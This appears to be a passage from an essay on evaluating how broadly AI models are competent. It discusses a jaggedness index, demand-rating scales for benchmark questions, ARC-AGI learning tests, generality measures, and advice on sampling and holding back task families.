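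Most people lag in at least one faculty, so comparing a system with humans also needs care. Burnell and colleagues write that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence. But if scores on the ten faculties follow bell curves and every pair correlates at 0.5, only one person in eleven is above the median in all ten. A system at the 40th percentile in attention and the 90th in everything else would therefore have a fairly ordinary human weakness, while one at the 1st percentile in attention and the 99th in everything else would be very unlike a person, and its weakness would matter much more.

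A model whose competence is clustered in certain tasks could still do well under either framework, because each ability contains many task families. Suppose testers measure reasoning with five families, and a model scores 95 percent in four of them and 20 percent in the fifth. Its average is 80 percent, which beats a median person who averages 70. If the testers leave out the fifth family, the results won't show the weakness.

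Because the Cattell-Horn-Carroll list is based on differences between people, it may also omit abilities that nearly all adults share. Hendrycks and colleagues partly correct for this by testing some very simple skills, such as finding every "x" in a passage. Burnell and colleagues also draw on brain imaging and studies of patients, which can reveal abilities that healthy people share. Both lists protect against a one-sided sample much better than a company's own choice of benchmarks does, but they can't guarantee that testers will find every family of tasks on which a model is weak.

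### The jaggedness index

Jaggedness is the unevenness of a model's abilities across tasks, usually judged against the human pattern. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, turn it into a number. They first convert the model's score on each task into a z-score, which is its distance from the human average in human standard deviations:

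*z<sub>i</sub> = (x<sub>i</sub> − μ<sub>i</sub>) / σ<sub>i</sub>*

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the model's score on task *i*, and *μ<sub>i</sub>* and *σ<sub>i</sub>* are the average and standard deviation of people's scores. They cut off extreme values at a limit such as 3, so that a z-score of 8 counts as 3 and one of −8 counts as −3. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the model's *N* z-scores around their average, *z̄*:

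*J = √[Σ(z<sub>i</sub> − z̄)² / N]*

An index of 0 means the model is equally far above or below people at every task. Morris and colleagues work through an example with two of Google's models and two benchmarks. The AIME is a school mathematics competition with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles.

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
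| AIME 2025 score | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| ARC-AGI-1 score | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% | 75% |
| AIME z-score | | | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 z-score | | | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average z-score | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the z-scores. That gives (1.99 + 1.02) ÷ 2, or about 1.50, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and (2.29 − 0.47) ÷ 2 = 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model improved at both tasks but more at the puzzles, so its profile became smoother. Morris and colleagues present this as an illustration of the method, not a measurement of how jagged the models are.

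The index depends greatly on which tasks testers choose. Suppose they add eight more examinations to the two tests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro has a z-score of 1.99 on each new one. Nine of its ten z-scores are now 1.99 and one is −1.02, so the index falls from 1.50 to 0.90. It fell by as much between the two generations of Gemini, but here the model hasn't changed. If the testers left out the puzzles, the index would be 0. A model tested only in its strong families can therefore get an excellent jaggedness index, just as it can get an excellent average.

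The index also depends on which people the models are compared with. In the example, Morris and colleagues compare the models with mathematical experts on the AIME but with ordinary people on the puzzles. If they used ordinary adults for the AIME too, and those adults averaged 2 with a standard deviation of 2, both models would reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, and their indexes would rise to 2.01 and 1.26. The limit also hides unevenness in very strong models. A model that is 4 standard deviations above the human average on one task and 12 above it on another gets a z-score of 3 for both, so its index is 0.

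Morris and colleagues discuss three kinds of task list. Lists of mental abilities are short, usually with ten to twenty main categories, but nobody has established how well these abilities predict how well a model does practical work. Lists of practical skills are easier to interpret but can be very long. The American job database O\*NET has 232 work activities, and a European equivalent has about 14,000 skills. The third kind lists the tasks people actually give to models. Its weights are closer to real demand, which the benchmark in Gans's model does not account for, but it will leave out tasks that people no longer give to models because the models failed at them.

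They also suggest comparing the jaggedness that benchmarks measure with the jaggedness that users experience. If users meet many more strange failures than the benchmarks predict, the benchmarks may be missing some families of tasks that the model does badly. Poor prompts could also cause these failures, so testers would have to examine them. Still, this is one of the few proposals that could reveal a family of tasks that nobody had thought to test.

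### Rating what each question demands

In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Nature, 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues rate every question on the same 18 scales to try to avoid the problem of comparing scores from different benchmarks. Eleven scales concern mental abilities such as attention, verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and understanding other minds. Five concern knowledge of everyday matters, natural science, applied science, formal science, and social science and the humanities. The last two rate how unusual a question is and how much material it contains. A separate figure records how hard the answer is to guess.

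Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or above. As a rule of thumb, one person in ten should be able to solve a question at level 2, one in a hundred at level 3, and so on. Zhou and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which gave 289,944 ratings. To check these, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900. Their consensus ratings had an average agreement of 0.86 with GPT-4o's, on an index where anything above 0.7 usually counts as good.

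Agreement doesn't prove that the levels mean what they should. One of the paper's examples is the Sally-Anne test, in which Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this may be level 4 for understanding other minds. By their rule of thumb, only one person in a thousand should pass it, but most schoolchildren do. They acknowledge that the scales still need proper calibration. For now, the levels are better for comparing questions than for comparing models with people.

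To find a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions whose demand on that scale is at least as high as on any other. They calculate the model's success rate at each level of demand and fit an S-shaped curve that falls as the demand rises. The ability is the level at which the curve passes 50 percent. For example, Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, so it should get about half the questions right at that level, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5. Repeating this for all 18 scales gives an ability profile.

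Unlike an average score, this ability does not depend on how many hard questions a test contains. Llama-3.1-405B answered 62 percent of the selected science questions correctly. If a tester copied the level-5 questions into the set hundreds of times, its average would fall below 40 percent, but the curve and the ability would stay the same. The calculation also uses no other model's results, whereas a general factor can change when researchers add models to the sample.

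The ratings explain why a model can score very differently on benchmarks that people all describe as reasoning tests. A small DeepSeek model scored 90.5 percent on GSM8K, 61.8 percent on the easy version of the competition test OlymMATH, 59.1 percent on the science test GPQA and 13.3 percent on the hard version of OlymMATH. A typical GSM8K question has a quantitative demand of only 2, well below the model's ability of 4.5, while the hard OlymMATH questions reach levels 4 and 5. GPQA requires less reasoning than the easy OlymMATH but much more scientific knowledge. So when someone reports that a model "can reason" because it passed one of these tests, the ratings show how much reasoning the test required.

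Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to check whether benchmarks measure what their makers claim. To pass, a benchmark had to include questions at many levels of the ability it was meant to measure and make only low demands on other abilities. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions. MedCalcBench, which is meant to test medical calculation, mainly tested whether a model could find the relevant details in a patient's notes. The questions in a civil service examination meant to test logical reasoning differed mostly in how much applied and social science they required. The researchers chose the cut-offs for "many levels" and "low demands" themselves, and hard questions usually require some other abilities too. A benchmark can therefore fail this check and still be useful, but its label is a poor guide to what a high score means.

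The profile is most useful if it predicts success on new questions. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models and trained a separate prediction program for each, using the demand ratings and the model's record of right and wrong answers. They compared pairs of questions, one that the model got right and one that it got wrong, and measured how often the program gave the first a higher chance of success. Guessing would score 50 percent. The programs scored 84 percent on new questions from familiar tasks, 81 percent when whole tasks were excluded from training, and 75 percent when whole benchmarks were excluded. A language model trained to predict success from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but worse on unfamiliar ones.

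These are good results for a difficult problem. To predict a model's performance on a held-out task, Kearns needed other models' scores on that task, whereas this method needs only the new questions and the model's own record on old ones. The fall from 84 to 75 percent shows how much a test on familiar tasks can make a prediction method look better than it is. Even the held-back benchmarks resembled the others in some ways. All of them used text, and the researchers excluded tasks with long answers or several valid ones, as well as questions on which two automatic graders disagreed. The results therefore don't show how well the method would predict success at negotiating a contract or managing a project.

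The 18 scales could also miss a competence cluster. Suppose two task families have the same ratings on every scale, but a model gets 95 percent of one right and 40 percent of the other. The program can't distinguish them, so if it was trained on equal numbers of each, it will predict about 67.5 percent for both. That prediction matches the model's average across the two families but is off by about 27.5 percentage points for each. Zhou and colleagues report errors of at most 4 percentage points in the average probabilities, so their result doesn't rule out hidden clusters.

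The tested models are now old. The strongest, OpenAI's o1, already answered 84 percent of the questions correctly, and few questions are at level 5 or above, so the set would be of little use for finding the limits of today's leading models. Zhou and colleagues designed the scales so that researchers can add harder levels without changing the existing ones.

### Learning a new task

The other methods mostly measure what a model can already do. In 2019 Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. Under this definition, a system that becomes good at an unfamiliar game after ten rounds is more intelligent than one that needs ten million, even if they end up playing equally well.

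Chollet's ARC-AGI tests put this idea into practice. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on that year's contest, states that people without training can solve all the tasks in the second version.

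Scores have nevertheless risen quickly. The best result on ARC-AGI-1 in the 2024 contest rose from 33 to 55.5 percent, according to ARC Prize (2024), the organisation behind the tests. ARC-AGI-2 was much harder at first. The winning score in the 2025 contest was 24 percent, at a cost of 20 cents per task, and Fourati gives about 18 percent for GPT-5 Pro. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reported that Google's Gemini Deep Think later reached 84.6 percent. Contest entries work under strict computing limits, so the gap between 24 and 84.6 percent reflects those limits as well as progress. The rise from GPT-5 Pro's score is still very large.

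ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with games whose rules players must discover as they go. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the main demands as novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. The organisation records every run and the model's reasoning. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, it wrote a winning strategy for each game and had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with that strategy. Such records can help testers distinguish kinds of failure, such as misunderstanding a rule and understanding it but planning badly.

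In 2024, ARC Prize knew of at least seven well-funded startups that had changed their priorities to work on ARC-AGI, and had heard of internal projects at several large companies. The prize money was partly meant to encourage this. As with Claude Opus 5's record on ARC-AGI-3, outsiders can't tell how much practice on similar puzzles contributed to a score, which makes the scores harder to interpret as a measure of learning. Suppose one system scores 80 percent after practising on a thousand similar puzzles, and another gets the same score after a million. The first is far more efficient by Chollet's definition, but the scores don't show it. ARC Prize can report the cost of solving each task, but not how much relevant practice a company's model had beforehand.

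A model still can't solve hidden puzzles with new rules by simple memorisation, so one that solves most of them has real skill at finding such rules. How far that skill extends is less certain. Dhar and colleagues found that ARC-AGI ranks models quite differently from LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. But votes partly reflect style, and in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's much larger collection of scores, abstract puzzles were among the five benchmarks that best predicted the rest.

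A single family of puzzles can't show breadth, however well it tests learning. A model could learn quickly from coloured grids and slowly from spoken instructions or a colleague's corrections. To measure breadth using Chollet's idea, testers would have to invent new tasks in many families and record how much the model improved with each example. A model with competence clusters would improve quickly in some families and little in others.

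### Generality instead of intelligence

It is debatable whether any of these methods measures intelligence. Dhar and colleagues avoid the debate by measuring only breadth of performance. They distinguish three assumptions behind tests of intelligence and argue that evaluators need only generality, the aim of doing well at many tasks. The other two are stability, the belief that some fixed set of tasks can represent all tasks, and realism, the belief that an underlying trait explains the results.

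They illustrate this with three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One trains a robot for all three sports. Another assumes that handball and badminton are representative, and builds a robot that fails at polo. The third looks for a general athletic ability, which doesn't exist because the sports make conflicting demands. The example shows why a fixed set of tests can mislead, but not that aiming for generality solves the problem, because the first engineer's robot was trained for every sport it would have to play. Nobody can train or test a language model on every task that people will give it.

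An average over many tasks can also conceal where a model fails. Dhar and colleagues point out that, of two models with the same average, one may fail only at the hardest tasks and the other only at trivial ones. They therefore plot each model's success rate against task difficulty and calculate how widely its successes are spread. They define generality as 1 divided by this spread, so a model whose successes all lie below a clear limit of difficulty counts as more general than one whose successes are scattered.

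As they define it, however, the measure gives lower scores to more able models. By their formula, a model that solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none beyond has a squared spread of 5³ ÷ 12 = 10.4 and a generality of 0.31. A better model that solves every task up to difficulty 10 and none beyond has a generality of only 0.11, because its squared spread is 10³ ÷ 12 = 83.3. The curve of success against difficulty is useful, but the single number makes sense only for comparing models of similar overall ability.

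Dhar and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for testing many tasks. If *m* is the number of questions per task and *n* the number of tasks, and constants are left out, their analysis gives two sources of error:

*error ≈ 1/√m + 1/√n*

As in Kish's formula, more questions per task reduce only the first part. The final formula, 1/√(*nm*), drops this distinction and understates the error. Suppose a model's true success rate varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Its average on five randomly drawn tasks will typically be about 13 points from its true average across all tasks, even if each task has a million questions. The final formula implies that enough questions could make this error as small as one likes.

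Both versions also assume a fair sample of tasks, so replacing "intelligence" with "generality" removes a dispute about words and hidden traits but leaves the sampling problem unsolved.

### Practical steps

Taken together, the proposals suggest that anyone testing a model's breadth should define the target domain before looking at which benchmarks exist. A law firm, for instance, could list the kinds of work its staff did over the past year and how much time each took, including work that is hard to grade, such as calming an angry client. If it started from the available benchmarks, it would probably end up with a list of questions with short, checkable answers.

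The next step is to draw task families at random from that list, and then tasks within each family. When money is short, adding families is usually better than adding tasks to families already in the test. Each family still needs enough tasks to distinguish a real weakness from bad luck. With 25 tasks, a success rate of 80 percent has a standard error of 8 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large drop but not a slight one.

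Testers should also hold back some whole families, chosen at random, and keep them from anyone who develops the model or adjusts its instructions. Holding back only individual questions would test whether the model can do more of the same. If the model passes in every held-back family, the number of families determines how large a weak area could remain. The figures below assume a domain with very many families and a model that always fails in its weak ones:

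| Held-back families, all passed | Largest share of weak families still plausible (95 percent confidence) |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

If the model sometimes passes in a weak family by luck, the true limits are higher. Testers can also predict the model's score in each held-back family from its other results, as Zhou and colleagues did with whole benchmarks, and check how far off the predictions are. Once developers have seen the tasks in a family, it is no longer a fair test of unfamiliar work, and testers need a new one.

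Finally, testers should report the score for each family, along with the number of tasks it is based on and a human comparison where one exists. They should also include the families they didn't test in the table, marked as untested. Customers can then apply their own weights, as Gans recommends, and see how much of their work the tests don't cover.
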